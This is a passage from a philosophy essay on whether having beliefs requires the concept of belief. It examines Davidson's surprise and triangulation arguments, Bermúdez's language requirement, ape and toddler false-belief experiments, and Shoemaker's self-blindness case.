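4. This awareness is a belief about a belief, namely that the earlier belief was false.
5. A belief about a belief requires the concept of belief.
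6. So to have any belief, a creature must have the concept of belief.

Davidson claims that no one can have a belief without having the concept of belief, but he does not hold that all thinking is self-conscious. A commuter who has the concept may believe for an hour that her train is on time without once noticing that she believes it. Davidson is also inclined to think that every surprise involves judging an earlier belief false, but he does not insist on this. He needs only the weaker claim that every believer is open to some surprises that involve such a judgement.

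### Two toys behind a screen

Psychologists can study how creatures that cannot speak react to something by measuring how long they look at it. In an experiment by Karen Wynn, five-month-old infants watched a toy go behind a screen and then saw a second toy join it. When the screen came down, there were sometimes two toys and sometimes only one, and the infants looked longer when there was one. Other researchers have found that monkeys also look longer at outcomes that conflict with what they have just seen.

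A single toy is not startling in itself. If the usual interpretation is correct, the infants looked longer because they expected two toys. But they need not have judged any belief false. They could have noticed the mismatch by comparing the two toys they expected with the one they saw, which requires thinking only about toys. Davidson's distinction between being startled and being surprised leaves out this kind of reaction, which depends on what the infant expected but does not require a thought about the expectation. The same is true of the dopamine signals in monkeys that expected juice.

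The main difficulty for the argument is that "surprise" can mean two things. It can mean a reaction to a violated expectation. Believers probably must be capable of this, since a creature that never registered such conflicts could hardly revise its beliefs, but it does not require a belief about a belief. "Surprise" can also mean realising that one was wrong. This does require a belief about a belief, but it is not obvious that every believer must be capable of it. Without some further reason, the argument seems convincing only to someone who switches between the two meanings.

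Davidson's reason is that if he believes there is a coin in his pocket, something might happen that would change his mind. That is plausible, but it shows only that believers must be able to revise their beliefs, and he goes on to describe surprise as "a further step". According to Helton, in *The Revisability View of Belief*, philosophers widely hold that a mental state is a belief only if it responds to evidence in some way. The gazelle at the waterhole meets that condition when it hears a rustle and stops believing that it is safe. Davidson needs to show that, to have beliefs, the gazelle must also be able to think that it was mistaken.

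A creature may even be able to distinguish a mistake from a change in the world without thinking about its beliefs. If the coin fell out on the stairs, the woman's belief that it was in her pocket was true at first, and then the world changed. If she left it on the kitchen table, her belief was false from the start. Fellows argues that anyone with the concept of belief must be able to tell changes in belief from changes in the world, and that language makes this possible by giving the contents of beliefs a stable form. But the woman could mark much of the difference with two thoughts about the coin, "The coin has gone" in the first case and "It was never here" in the second. She needs the concept of belief to connect the empty pocket with what she had taken to be true, for instance when explaining why she walked past the cash machine.

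Bennett holds that creatures without language cannot have beliefs about the past. His view would also mean that animals cannot believe "It was never here", but it does not support the claim that every believer has the concept of belief.

### Could a concept supply what surprise does not?

Fellows identifies the weakness in Davidson's case by asking why a creature with beliefs must be able to monitor them, when events can cancel, change or create them without any reflection. In his example, he and his dog Fido both notice a bone-shaped piece of plastic on the lawn. Fido bites it, drops it and walks away. Fellows inspects it and stops believing that it is a bone. Fido also seems to have given up a false belief.

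Fellows resists this conclusion by arguing from the nature of concepts. If all red things were round and all round things were red, the concepts *red* and *round* would apply to the same objects. They would still be different concepts, because something could have been red without being round. He infers that having a concept requires some grasp of what it would apply to in situations that do not occur. To believe that there is a bone on the lawn, Fido would need to be able to think about what would and would not count as a bone.

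Fellows then borrows an account of such thinking from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. To decide whether B would be the case if A were, one adds A to one's existing beliefs, makes the smallest changes that restore consistency, and checks whether B follows. For example, someone may wonder whether a picnic would go ahead if it rained. She adds "It is raining" to her beliefs, drops "The grass is dry" and concludes that the picnic would be off. Logicians call a set of statements consistent if all of them could be true together. Fellows concludes that a creature that thinks in this way must have the concept of truth, and therefore the concept of belief.

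The last inference is doubtful. The person planning the picnic thinks about rain and grass. She has to keep her suppositions consistent, but she does not have to think that they are consistent, just as a cyclist can keep her balance without thinking about her centre of gravity. Ramsey's procedure mentions beliefs because it describes reasoning, and a description can use concepts that the reasoner lacks. Fellows has given a good reason to think that having concepts requires some ability to deal with possibilities, but he has not shown that this ability includes thinking about beliefs.

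The philosopher David Beisecker replied to Fellows in *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk* (2002). He finds the new arguments unpersuasive and doubts that the concept of belief deserves the special importance Davidson and Fellows give it. His doctoral dissertation, *Recipes for the Simple-Minded*, offers an alternative, which accepts that a creature with a mind must be able to get things right or wrong "by its own lights". Maps and calculators fail this test because people set their standards of correctness. Frogs may fail it too, if the only standard for them is what natural selection has equipped them to do.

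On Beisecker's account, a creature can have standards of its own if it acts on expectations and changes them when events violate them. Suppose that a fox expects to find eggs under a certain hedge, finds none on several visits and then begins to search elsewhere. The fox's own expectation failed and the fox itself changed it, so an observer can describe the error without saying what foxes evolved to do. More flexible creatures can make subtler errors. Beisecker does not claim to explain the ability to reason with others about how the world is, but he thinks that Davidson, by tying thought to language, overlooks important differences among creatures without language.

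Davidson could reply that the fox has treated its expectation as useless and not as false. In *The Emergence of Thought*, he grants that mice are very good at telling cats from trees, lions and snakes, but denies that this gives a mouse the concept of a cat. To have that concept, the mouse would have to make sense of judging something to be a cat when it is not one. A mouse that runs from a furry cushion might be making a mistake about cats, or it might be responding correctly to furry things of a certain size. If the mouse later learns to ignore the cushion while still fleeing from cats, Beisecker can say that the mouse's own learning has distinguished between these two possibilities. Davidson would also require the mouse to understand that it had misclassified the cushion, though he asserts this requirement more than he argues for it.

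### How much the concept of belief contains

Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "concept of belief", which can mean a demanding ability or a modest one. Having the concept in the demanding sense means understanding that people can misrepresent the world and why they do. Children of two and three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", so it is hard to deny that they have beliefs. Psychologists disagree about whether false-belief experiments show that children gain this understanding only at about four or already have it in infancy. Both answers are a problem for Davidson. If children gain it at about four, they talk and have beliefs before they have the concept of belief. If infants have it, the concept does not depend on language.

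In the modest sense, a creature has the concept of belief if it has some grasp that the world can differ from how it takes the world to be. Davidson gives this interpretation some support, since he closely connects the concept of belief with the idea of objective truth and treats surprise, which a creature can show without speaking, as a sign of it. The infants in front of the screen arguably qualify, since they expected two toys and took notice when they saw one. But if that is enough, a creature can have the concept of belief without being able to speak or to think "I was wrong". The modest interpretation therefore makes it more plausible that every believer has the concept, but it gives up the link between belief and higher-order thought. It also fits badly with Davidson's description of surprise as involving "a belief about a belief".

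Another objection is that creatures must be able to believe something before they can have beliefs about their beliefs. Davidson would deny that either comes first. He holds that beliefs, desires, intentions and the concept of belief depend on one another so closely that they must emerge together. He acknowledges that this makes the development of a child's mind very hard to describe. He thinks we have words for the movements of a creature without thoughts and for the thoughts of a speaker, but none for what lies in between.

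Davidson does suggest marking the stages by how much a language can express. The simplest language has only names and predicates, so it has a finite number of sentences. Adding words such as "and" and "not" makes the number infinite. Adding "some" and "all" is a larger step, because an interpreter then has to find structure inside the simplest sentences and connect their parts with objects. Davidson thinks speech reaches the level he associates with thought only at this step. This gives a standard for languages, but does not explain why a child who can say "doggy gone" must lack the belief that the dog has gone.

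### Objective truth and other people

The second part of Davidson's case concerns language. If the woman with the coin has the concept of belief, she understands that she is right only if the coin is in her pocket, whatever she thinks. She therefore has the idea of a reality independent of her beliefs, which Davidson calls the concept of objective truth. An animal can tell colours and shapes apart, learn to find more food and react to new things as it reacted to similar old ones, but in Davidson's view none of these abilities shows that it has this idea.

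Conversation does show that the speakers have the concept of objective truth. Two people who disagree about whether a pocket holds a coin must be thinking about the same pocket and the same question, and each must take the other to be doing so. But Davidson also has to show that a creature can get this concept *only* by communicating, and he writes, "I confess I do not know how to show this." He adds that he has no idea how else anyone could acquire it.

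Davidson offers an analogy instead of a proof. He compares the case to triangulation, the surveyor's method of finding distances. Someone who cannot move can tell in which direction a tree lies, but may have no way of telling how far away it is. Suppose he walks 100 metres at right angles to his first line of sight. If the tree now lies at 45 degrees to his path, it is 100 metres from where he started. Davidson imagines two creatures at the ends of such a base line, each reacting to the same object. Language forms the line between them, and it gives both the idea of how things are objectively.

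The analogy is awkward because a surveyor can measure the distance alone, by walking from one end of the line to the other. A solitary creature might similarly compare what it took to be the case yesterday with what it finds today.

Davidson's earlier work on interpretation does not fill the gap either. An interpreter who meets speakers of an unknown language cannot tell what their words mean without knowing what they believe, or what they believe without knowing what their words mean. Davidson's solution is to hold their beliefs constant, by assuming they are mostly true, and then work out the meanings. As Fellows notes, this supports the claim that anyone who interprets speech has beliefs about beliefs. Davidson needs the converse, that anyone who has beliefs about beliefs interprets speech, which does not follow.

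In *The Emergence of Thought* Davidson tries to explain why the company of other creatures matters. He mentions monkeys that make different sounds for snakes, eagles and lions. Other monkeys respond by climbing, running or hiding. A creature that has learned how another's reactions are linked to events can expect a lion when it hears the lion call, but occasionally no lion comes. Davidson thinks that such failures make the idea of error possible, although he does not attribute that idea to the monkeys.

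One might reply that a solitary creature has the same room for error. It can learn to expect fire when it sees smoke, and be disappointed when the "smoke" turns out to be mist. Davidson can fairly answer that mist is not *about* fire and so cannot be mistaken about it, whereas another creature's call is a response to the same world and can be out of place. But a solitary creature's own responses can be out of place too.

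### What Arthur could learn alone

Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, agrees that conversation gives people a use for the idea of error. Suppose a companion points at what is plainly a hedgehog and says "rabbit". He might use the word differently, but if he has always used "rabbit" to mean rabbit, and he cannot see the animal's head from where he stands, it makes better sense to conclude that he is mistaken. Ludwig doubts that conversation is the only source of the idea. Someone might review a calculation after relying on it has led to trouble, or change her mind when evidence contradicts her belief.

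Arthur's failure with the metal is a more difficult case, since he may have learned only that this metal needs a hotter fire. But suppose he also scratches marks on a wall to record where he has buried food. One day he digs in a place he has marked, finds nothing, remembers that he moved the food and corrects the mark. He now seems to treat a mark as something that can be wrong, though he has never met another creature. If he can also treat his memories as things that can be wrong, he is close to having the idea of a false belief.

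How close Arthur comes to the ordinary idea of truth depends on what he understands about the marks. *Awareness of belief* describes someone who can tell which maps get her where she wants to go but has no idea why they work. She cannot explain that a map misled her *because* it misrepresented the town. Similarly, a creature could tell which beliefs lead to success and which to failure without understanding that the failures happen because the beliefs are false. If Arthur merely stops relying on marks that have led him to the wrong place, he is like this map-reader. If he works out that a mark misled him because the food had moved, he is using something much closer to the idea of truth. Nothing in the story makes this impossible for a creature that lives alone.

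Researchers could look for a simpler version of this ability in real animals. *Metacognition, Agency, and Errors* proposes studying animals that correct their own mistakes without being told they have made one. It argues that such animals must grasp a norm and want to follow it. But the norm could concern only the action. An orangutan that puts a tool in the wrong hole and takes it out again may understand that the tool doesn't go there without understanding that it had a false belief about where the tool goes.

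### Verheggen's defence

All these examples assume that a solitary creature can have definite thoughts. Claudine Verheggen, who wrote *Donald Davidson's Triangulation Argument* with Robert Myers, defends Davidson by rejecting that assumption. She starts from his second use of triangulation. In *The Second Person*, Davidson asks what a dog is responding to when it salivates at the sound of a bell. The answer could be the bell, the vibrating air near its ears or the activity in its nerves, since each helps cause the response. People naturally say "the bell" because that is what they themselves notice. Davidson concludes that a creature's responses are about one thing rather than another only if a second creature responds both to the same thing and to the first creature.

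Ludwig explains why this is not enough. Two people watching television share many causes of their reactions, including the light in front of the screen, the screen, the signal in the cable box and the Big Bang. Adding a second viewer does not single out one of these causes. Verheggen accepts this and also allows that a solitary creature is no worse off than two lions that react to the same gazelle and to each other, because it too can respond repeatedly to similar causes. It can look at a table, turn away and look again, or see the table and then touch it.

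In her view, only thinkers themselves can settle which cause their thoughts are about, and they can do so only if they have the concept of objectivity and talk with one another. Triangulation therefore "accomplishes both tasks at once", giving thoughts their content and giving thinkers the idea that thoughts can be true or false. This answers the objection from solitary learning. Arthur cannot get the idea of error from a mark on the wall, because he has no definite thoughts about the mark or the food until he talks with someone.

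This argument is the strongest support for Davidson's claim that every believer needs the concept of belief, and it does not depend on surprise. The problem is that if the two viewers settle what they are thinking about by deciding that it is the screen, they must already be able to think about the screen. Ludwig suggests a more charitable interpretation, in which having definite thoughts and having the concept of objectivity are parts of one pattern of behaviour. An observer cannot find one part without the other, and finds both only where creatures can converse.

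Ludwig admires this proposal but is not convinced. It assumes that something which can be specified independently determines what each thought is about. Davidson supported that assumption by arguing that language is public, so that any interpreter could in principle work out what a speaker means. But this applies to thoughts in general only if thought requires language. Davidson argued that it does, on the grounds that thought requires the concept of objectivity and only communication can provide this concept. Ludwig points out that this reasoning is circular, because the claim that only communication can provide the concept is both the intended conclusion and part of the support for a premise.

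Verheggen could avoid the circularity by showing in detail how conversation fixes what thoughts are about. Ludwig finds a sketch of such an account in her work. Until someone completes it, anyone who already doubts that thought requires language has little reason to deny that Arthur has thoughts about his metal.

Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, proposes a more charitable reading on which Davidson is not committed to so strong a claim. That reading must account for his statement in *Rational Animals* that "a creature cannot have a thought unless it has language". Other philosophers address separately his claim that the concept of belief requires language. *Animal Minds* (1998) argues, against both Davidson and Bennett, that a creature without language could have beliefs about its own beliefs and those of others, whereas José Luis Bermúdez holds, for different reasons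 from Davidson's, that thinking about thoughts does require language. An ape without language that could think "I was wrong" would refute Davidson's claim about language, but not his claim that every believer has the concept of belief. A counterexample to the latter would be a creature that has beliefs but could never have such a thought.

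## What recognising another mind requires

An ape cannot say "I was wrong", so researchers looking for thoughts about beliefs in creatures without language mostly study how they respond to others' beliefs. The thought "he is wrong" uses the same concept of belief as "I was wrong" but is easier to test, because an experimenter can control what someone else has seen.

### Cues, sights and beliefs

Suppose a low-ranking chimpanzee wants a banana and a dominant rival is nearby. She could predict his behaviour in three ways. She may have learned that a rival who faces a banana usually takes it. She can follow this rule without any idea of what goes on in his mind, as a driver expects a car to turn when its indicator flashes. Or she may keep track of what he sees and wants, and understand that he wants fruit but can't see this banana because a rock hides it. Or she may think that he has a false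 belief. If he saw someone put the banana behind the rock but didn't see them take it away, she will expect him to go to the rock because he thinks the banana is still there.

Predicting behaviour from cues requires only first-order states, while attributing a false belief requires a higher-order state. Tracking what another animal sees is harder to classify. Seeing is a mental state, so a thought about it seems to be higher-order, but the chimpanzee might think only that nothing stands between the rival's eyes and the banana, a fact about positions in space. Even if she does think about his mind, she need not understand that minds can get things wrong, because he can see the banana or know where it is only if it is really there. A creature could get by very well without the concept of belief by sorting others into those who know and those who don't.

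Psychologists also distinguish what someone sees from how it looks to them. According to *Canine perspective-taking*, human children understand what others see towards the end of their first year, and how things look to others at least two years later. This later ability comes closer to the concept of belief, because things can look different from how they are.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the usual test for the full concept to 1978, when Dennett, Bennett and Gilbert Harman each suggested it in reply to a paper on whether chimpanzees attribute mental states. The test uses a false belief, so anyone who simply expects people to act on the facts will predict wrongly. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes the version most often given to children. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, then another doll, Anne,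 moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will think the marble is. Children usually answer correctly only from about the age of four.

### Bermúdez's argument that thinking about thoughts takes words

In *Thinking Without Words* (2003), the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez accepts that animals think about the world, but denies that they can think about thoughts. His argument, which *Animal Minds* summarises, runs roughly as follows:

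1. To think about a thought, a creature must hold it in mind as something to consider.
2. A thought is abstract, so a creature can hold it in mind only by means of something concrete that expresses it.
3. Only a sentence of a natural language, whether spoken, written or imagined, can do this.
4. So a creature without language cannot think about thoughts.

Step 3 rules out two alternatives. Pictures and maps can represent the world, but they don't show how one thought follows from another. A map can show a banana behind a rock, but no part of it means "if" or "not". Many cognitive scientists believe that brains also use an inner code, or "language of thought", but its sentences would be unconscious, so nobody could hold them in mind and examine them.

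Bermúdez accepts that animals can track what others perceive and what they are trying to do. Seeing a banana is a relation to the banana, which another animal can represent without representing any thought. But if a rival wrongly believes that there is a banana behind a rock, his belief cannot be a relation to that banana, because there isn't one. To attribute the belief, a chimpanzee would have to represent the rival's thought. If Bermúdez is right, no creature without language can recognise its own mistakes either, and anyone who holds that rationality requires this ability must conclude that animals without language are not rational.

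Step 1 may require too much. Someone who checks whether an argument is valid must hold its premises in mind and examine them, but a child who expects Sally to look in the basket can think "for Sally, the marble is in the basket" while attending only to the marble, the basket and Sally. Bermúdez could reply that to predict what Sally will do, the child must work out how Sally's belief fits together with what she wants and what else she believes. But in such a simple case, this takes no more logic than the child uses to look for her own marble.

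Step 3 is also open to question. The chimpanzee might remember the banana behind the rock, connect that memory with her rival, and keep it separate from her own up-to-date record of where the banana is. An image used in this way could represent a belief about a location, though not the belief that the market will close if it rains. An animal that relied on such images could therefore attribute some beliefs but not others.

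In a criticism of Davidson reported in *Animal Minds*, the philosopher Robert Lurz points out that people routinely attribute beliefs to dogs on the basis of behaviour alone. Another animal could in principle use the same evidence. This is a good reply to the view that only speech can reveal beliefs. Bermúdez can accept it, because an animal might have plenty of evidence about a rival's belief and still be unable to represent that belief.

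For many years the experimental results were consistent with Bermúdez's view. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes a game by Juliane Kaminski and colleagues in which a chimpanzee and a competitor took turns to choose from three buckets, two of which held food. Both players saw one piece of food go into a bucket, but only the chimpanzee saw where the other piece went. When the competitor had already chosen out of sight, the chimpanzee tended to avoid the bucket they had both seen filled, as though she expected it to be empty. She was taking account of what the competitor had seen, but she did not need to attribute a false belief. Apes failed several other tasks in which they had to choose food based on somebody's false belief.

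### Where apes expect a mistaken man to search

In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), Krupenye, Kano and colleagues measured where apes looked instead of what they chose. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans watched short films about a quarrel between a man and King Kong, an ape-like character. In one film Kong hid in one of two haystacks, and in the other he stole a stone and hid it in one of two boxes. The apes first saw the man watch the hiding and then search in the right place. In the test scene Kong or the stone moved to the other hiding place and then disappeared. The man came back and moved towards a point midway between the two places, while an eye-tracker recorded which one the ape looked at first.

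In one version of the test scene, the man saw the object moved to the second hiding place and missed only its disappearance, so he should have searched the second place. In the other version he missed the move as well, so he should have searched the first. An ape that always expected him to search the first place, or always the second, would have been wrong in one version. The apes also couldn't have been looking where they themselves thought the object was, because they had seen it disappear.

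Of the 40 apes that watched the haystack film, 30 looked at a haystack as the man approached, and 20 of these looked first at the one where he would have thought Kong was. If the apes had looked at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 10% of the time. The result was clearer for the second film, in which 22 of 30 apes looked at a box and 17 of these looked first at the one where the man would have thought the stone was. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

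Krupenye and colleagues concede that the apes could have followed a rule that agents search for things where they last saw them. The psychologists Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli have made this kind of objection to all the evidence for mindreading in animals. An ape can learn about someone's mind only from what it observes, such as where he stood and which way he faced. If it can infer his belief from these facts and then predict his behaviour, it could also have a rule that predicts his behaviour directly from them. A rule that covers men attacking creatures in haystacks would have to be quite abstract, and the apes would need other rules to succeed in other experiments. A single ability to attribute mental states might seem a simpler explanation, but an explanation that is simpler for a scientist to write down isn't necessarily true of the ape.

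### Screens that only look opaque

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a test to distinguish mindreading from following rules about behaviour, and Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk later refined it. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of mirrored goggles that look the same from the outside except for the colour of their rims, and finds that she can see through only one pair. Two people then put the goggles on, and she begs one of them for food. She has never watched anyone wear the goggles, so she has no rule about how wearers behave and must rely on her own experience.

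Penn and Povinelli reported that chimpanzees failed a version of this test with visored buckets. In *The goggles experiment*, Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015) tried two further versions at a sanctuary in Uganda. In the first, 25 chimpanzees learned that a face mask was either opaque or see-through. An experimenter then held up the mask, which looked the same in both cases, and turned towards a toy. The chimpanzees followed her gaze to the correct side in about 60% of trials, whichever mask they had experienced. Human 18-month-olds had passed a very similar test. Karg and colleagues suggest that following a gaze takes a chimpanzee so little effort that it may do so automatically, without considering what the other can see.

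In the second experiment, 18 chimpanzees could steal food from either of two boxes, but the experimenter pulled the food away if she saw a hand in the box. One box had an opaque lid. The other had a lid of fine black mesh, which the chimpanzees had been able to see through while it was open. Once closed, both lids looked opaque from the chimpanzees' side, but the experimenter could still see through the mesh. The chimpanzees chose the box with the opaque lid about 56% of the time, or between 13 and 14 times in 24 trials, where chance would give 12. They showed no preference when the experimenter left the room. The effect was statistically significant but very small. The same chimpanzees had chosen correctly at least 83% of the time at the end of training, when they only had to notice which box the experimenter was facing.

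In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues combined this idea with the films about Kong. They introduced 47 apes to a white cloth barrier, which was opaque for 23 and see-through at close range for the other 24, though the two versions looked identical from a distance. All the apes then watched the same film, in which the man hid behind such a barrier while Kong moved an object from one box to the other and then took it away. If apes use their own experience, only those that knew the opaque barrier should expect the man to search the first box.

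The apes' first looks did not differ between the groups. The researchers also measured the difference between the time each ape spent looking at the first box and the second, as a fraction of its total looking time. Of the 30 apes that looked at either box, the 13 that knew the opaque barrier favoured the first box, while the 17 that knew the see-through barrier had no clear preference. A difference this large between the groups would arise by chance about 3% of the time, which is weaker evidence given that first looks did not differ. But looking times in the earlier experiment had shown the same preference, and several studies of people have also found looking times more consistent than first looks.

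These results count against the simple rule that agents search where they last saw things, because both groups watched the man do the same things. But Kano and colleagues acknowledge that a modified rule could explain the difference. The apes might have learned whether the barrier blocks a line of sight, and expected the man to search the last place to which he had a clear line. They would still be applying something they had learned about the barrier from their own case to somebody else, but they wouldn't need to think about anybody's experience.

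### Something between a rule and a belief

The psychologist Ian Apperly and the philosopher Stephen Butterfill describe a simpler system that could produce many of the same predictions. It records which objects have come into an agent's view and where the agent last encountered each one. Kano and colleagues accept that such a system could pass their test, because an agent generally searches for an object where he last encountered it.

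The system should fail when a belief is about what something *is*. Suppose a man sees a heavily disguised woman go into a library and doesn't realise that she is his sister. When he wants to find his sister, he will look elsewhere. A system that records only people and places would place his sister in the library and predict that he will look there. To predict correctly, an observer has to represent how the man thinks of the woman. Kano and colleagues recommend testing apes with beliefs of this kind.

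In *Do Infants and Nonhuman Animals Attribute Mental States?* (2018), the philosopher Tyler Burge proposes an even less demanding explanation. He argues that an animal can represent another as sensing things, retaining information from its senses and directing its actions at targets, without representing anything mental. Very simple organisms do all this, he says, but have no minds. In his view, psychologists miss this possibility because they wrongly assume that an animal must either read minds or react to outward behaviour. An ape could therefore expect the man to search a box because he still carries information that leads him there, much as one might explain why a robot vacuum cleaner returns to where its charging dock used to be.

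If Burge is right, an ape could pass every test described so far without a higher-order state. Attributing a false belief takes more than representing that another's retained information doesn't match the world, though one may object that the two are close. An animal that thinks "he is wrong about the box", rather than just "his information leads him to the box", treats his state as something that can be true or false, which is what "I was wrong" requires. The disguised sister example would help here too, because the man would go to the library on the basis of retained information about where she is.

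Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017), in *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, report that apes also passed a test that one-year-old infants pass, in which they had to help someone. This makes it less likely that the positive results come only from some peculiarity of eye movements. It does not by itself rule out Burge's explanation or Apperly and Butterfill's, because an animal could also help someone by tracking where that person last encountered an object.

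### Pointing for a partner who does not know

Townrow and Krupenye studied ignorance instead of false belief in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (2025). A bonobo watched an experimenter hide food under one of three cups. A second experimenter sat opposite and either watched through a window in a barrier or had his view blocked. He then waited for ten seconds, looking over the cups and wondering aloud where the food was. If he found it, the bonobo got it. Three male bonobos, Nyota, Kanzi and Teco, each completed 24 trials of each kind. They pointed more often and more quickly when their partner had not seen the food being hidden. The odds of pointing were about 71% lower when he had seen it.

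This result is clearer than a small difference in looking time, but it comes from only three animals. One of them, Kanzi, was famous for communicating with printed symbols, so he is not an ideal example of an animal without words.

Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, doubt that the bonobos represented their partner's ignorance. They imagine a prisoner chained in a dungeon, with the key outside the window. When a stranger passes, the prisoner bangs on the window and points at the key, although he has no idea what the stranger knows. The bonobos might likewise have pointed just in case, without any view about what their partner knew when the barrier blocked his sight. To show that apes represent ignorance, researchers would need to find that apes have expectations about an ignorant person. Apes might expect him to look for information, for example,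 or be surprised if he found food at his first attempt among 50 hiding places. In their *Reply to Royka and Santos*, Townrow and Krupenye agree that their experiment alone cannot rule out this interpretation, but they think their own fits better with the other evidence on apes.

Learning about rewards could also explain the difference. Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, notes that the bonobos had learned in training that a partner who watches the hiding will hand over the food without any pointing. When the partner had not watched, he had to guess among three cups, so keeping still earned them food only a third of the time. Townrow and Krupenye found no sign that the bonobos changed their behaviour during the test, but habits formed in earlier dealings with people would not appear as a change during the test. Even if the bonobos did recognise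 ignorance, this would not show that they had the concept of belief, because a person who has no idea where the food is does not have a mistaken belief about it.

### Toddlers who do not look where they should

The films about Kong follow a design that Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra used in 2007 with two-year-olds, who seemed to expect a person to act on a false belief. That result has not held up well. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* tested 160 children aged 24 to 26 months, with two of the original authors taking part. Only about half the children looked to the right place even when they didn't have to consider anyone's beliefs. If children don't predict the action in that simple case, where they look can't show whether they understand false beliefs.

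A much larger collaboration, ManyBabies 2, began with the easier distinction between knowledge and ignorance. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) report that 703 adults looked in different places depending on whether a character knew where to go. The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not show the predicted difference, although toddlers in pilot studies had anticipated simple goal-directed actions. The study did not test false belief. Its result somewhat weakens the case that toddlers spontaneously track what others know, but the test may have missed an ability they had.

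*Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) reports a study in which 27-month-old children distinguished "know" from "think" and looked in a way that favoured the more certain speaker. This shows some sensitivity to differences in certainty, but a child can trust "I know" over "I think" without understanding that beliefs can be false.

The failures with toddlers do not directly refute the findings with apes. The version in which the person misses both the move and the removal has been the harder one to replicate in humans, but it produced a positive result in the barrier experiment with apes. The researchers suggest that dramatic films may have held the apes' attention better. But much the same team ran both ape experiments, and most of the apes in the second had also taken part in the first. A positive result from an independent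 group with new animals could provide much stronger support. For now, there is good evidence that apes track what others can see, and suggestive but disputed evidence that they track false beliefs about where things are.

### "He is wrong" and "I was wrong"

An ape that could recognise another's mistake might also be able to recognise its own, depending on how the two abilities are related. On one account, a creature first notices its own mental states and then supposes that others have similar ones in similar circumstances. The goggles test draws on this idea, since the animal has to use its own experience to work out what another can see. Kano and colleagues mention a parallel in birds of the crow family, which use their own experience of stealing to protect their food stores from thieves. But a bird can learn from stealing that food hidden while others are watching disappears, without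 first noticing anything about its own mind.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks that the ability to read other people's minds comes first, and that people know their own beliefs by turning it on themselves. In his view, they interpret their own behaviour, circumstances, feelings and inner speech, usually so quickly that they seem to be looking directly inside. He supports this with evidence that people sincerely give wrong explanations of their own behaviour. When Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose among identical pairs of stockings, the shoppers tended to prefer the pair on the far right and said it was better quality. Such errors show that people sometimes interpret themselves as they would interpret a stranger, but not that they always do.

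On a third account, the two abilities develop together, because learning what a belief is means learning to apply the concept both to oneself and to others. Davidson's triangulation argument leads to a view like this, though one could hold the view without accepting that the concept of belief requires language.

| Account | A creature that recognises its own mistakes but never another's | A creature that recognises others' mistakes but never its own |
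|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge comes first | Possible, if it has not extended what it knows about itself to others | Impossible |
| Mindreading turned on oneself | Impossible | Possible, if it does not turn the ability on itself or lacks the information to do so |
| The two develop together | Impossible, except where something interferes with using the concept on others | Impossible, except where something such as poor memory interferes with using it on itself |

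These predictions concern judgements that a belief is false. An animal that declines a difficult test but shows no understanding of other minds would be a counterexample to Carruthers only if it declined because of a thought about its own mental state, and he denies that this is why it declines.

Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington showed children a sweet box that turned out to contain pencils, then asked what they had thought was inside before it was opened. Most three-year-olds answered "pencils", as if they had never been mistaken. They were also likely to say that another child who had not looked inside would expect pencils. Children generally begin to answer both questions correctly at around the same age. This fits the view that they use the same concept to understand their own false beliefs and other people's, and there is no sign that they understand their own first.

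Recognising a mistake always requires identifying a belief one no longer has. A defender of self-knowledge can object that this makes the question about the child's own belief unfairly hard, but the woman with the empty pocket faces the same difficulty. She has already given up her belief about the coin, so she has to remember having it, or work out from what she did that she must have had it. Direct awareness of her present states would not be enough, and in this respect she is more like someone thinking about another person.

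That similarity makes Carruthers's account more attractive for mistakes than for states such as thirst, but it does not show that each creature must meet other minds before it can think "I was wrong". Carruthers holds that mindreading is largely innate and evolved for dealing with others. A creature born with it could apply it to itself even if it grew up alone, as Arthur the superdog did. On Carruthers's view, the idea of being wrong may exist because of the social life of a creature's ancestors, whereas Davidson thinks that each thinker needs someone to talk to.

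## Whether rational revision requires knowing what one believes

Davidson uses claims about language to connect rationality with thoughts about one's own beliefs. Other philosophers reach a similar conclusion by considering how people change their minds for good reasons. Suppose Joan reads in a leaflet that the library never opens on Mondays, and believes it. Later her brother tells her that he borrowed a novel there last Monday, and she believes that too. Then she realises they can't both be true. She considers how old the leaflet is and how often her brother mixes up days, rings the library, and gives up one of the beliefs.

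Joan seems to think about her own beliefs at some point in this story. The dispute is over whether she has to, and whether a creature that couldn't would be less rational.

### A person who could know her mind only from outside

The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker approached this question by imagining a condition he called self-blindness. A self-blind person is as intelligent and rational as anyone else, and has concepts such as belief, desire and intention. She can wonder whether she believes that the library is shut, but she can find out only as other people would, by observing what she does and says. Everyone sometimes fails to notice some of their own beliefs, but a self-blind person has no other way of knowing about any of hers. Parrott (2017), in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*, compares her to a colour-blind person who has to learn about colours from a book.

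Shoemaker argued against the theory that people know their own minds through an "inner sense" that works much like sight. People who lose their sight can still reason as well as before. If introspection were a sense, people should also be able to lose it without becoming less rational, which Shoemaker argued is impossible.

One of his arguments is about revision. MIT's *Rationalism* (2015), a set of seminar notes on self-knowledge, gives it in roughly these steps:

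1. A rational creature revises its attitudes in response to new experience, in a way that makes them more consistent and coherent.
2. To remove inconsistencies rationally, it must know what its attitudes are.
3. So a rational creature cannot be self-blind.

The obvious objection to step 2 is that revision could happen automatically, below the level of the person. Joan's brain might register the conflict between the leaflet and her brother's story and drop whichever belief had less support before she noticed anything. Much everyday revision is presumably like this. Someone who thinks a bus is coming, and then sees that it is a lorry, doesn't have to review her beliefs to change her mind.

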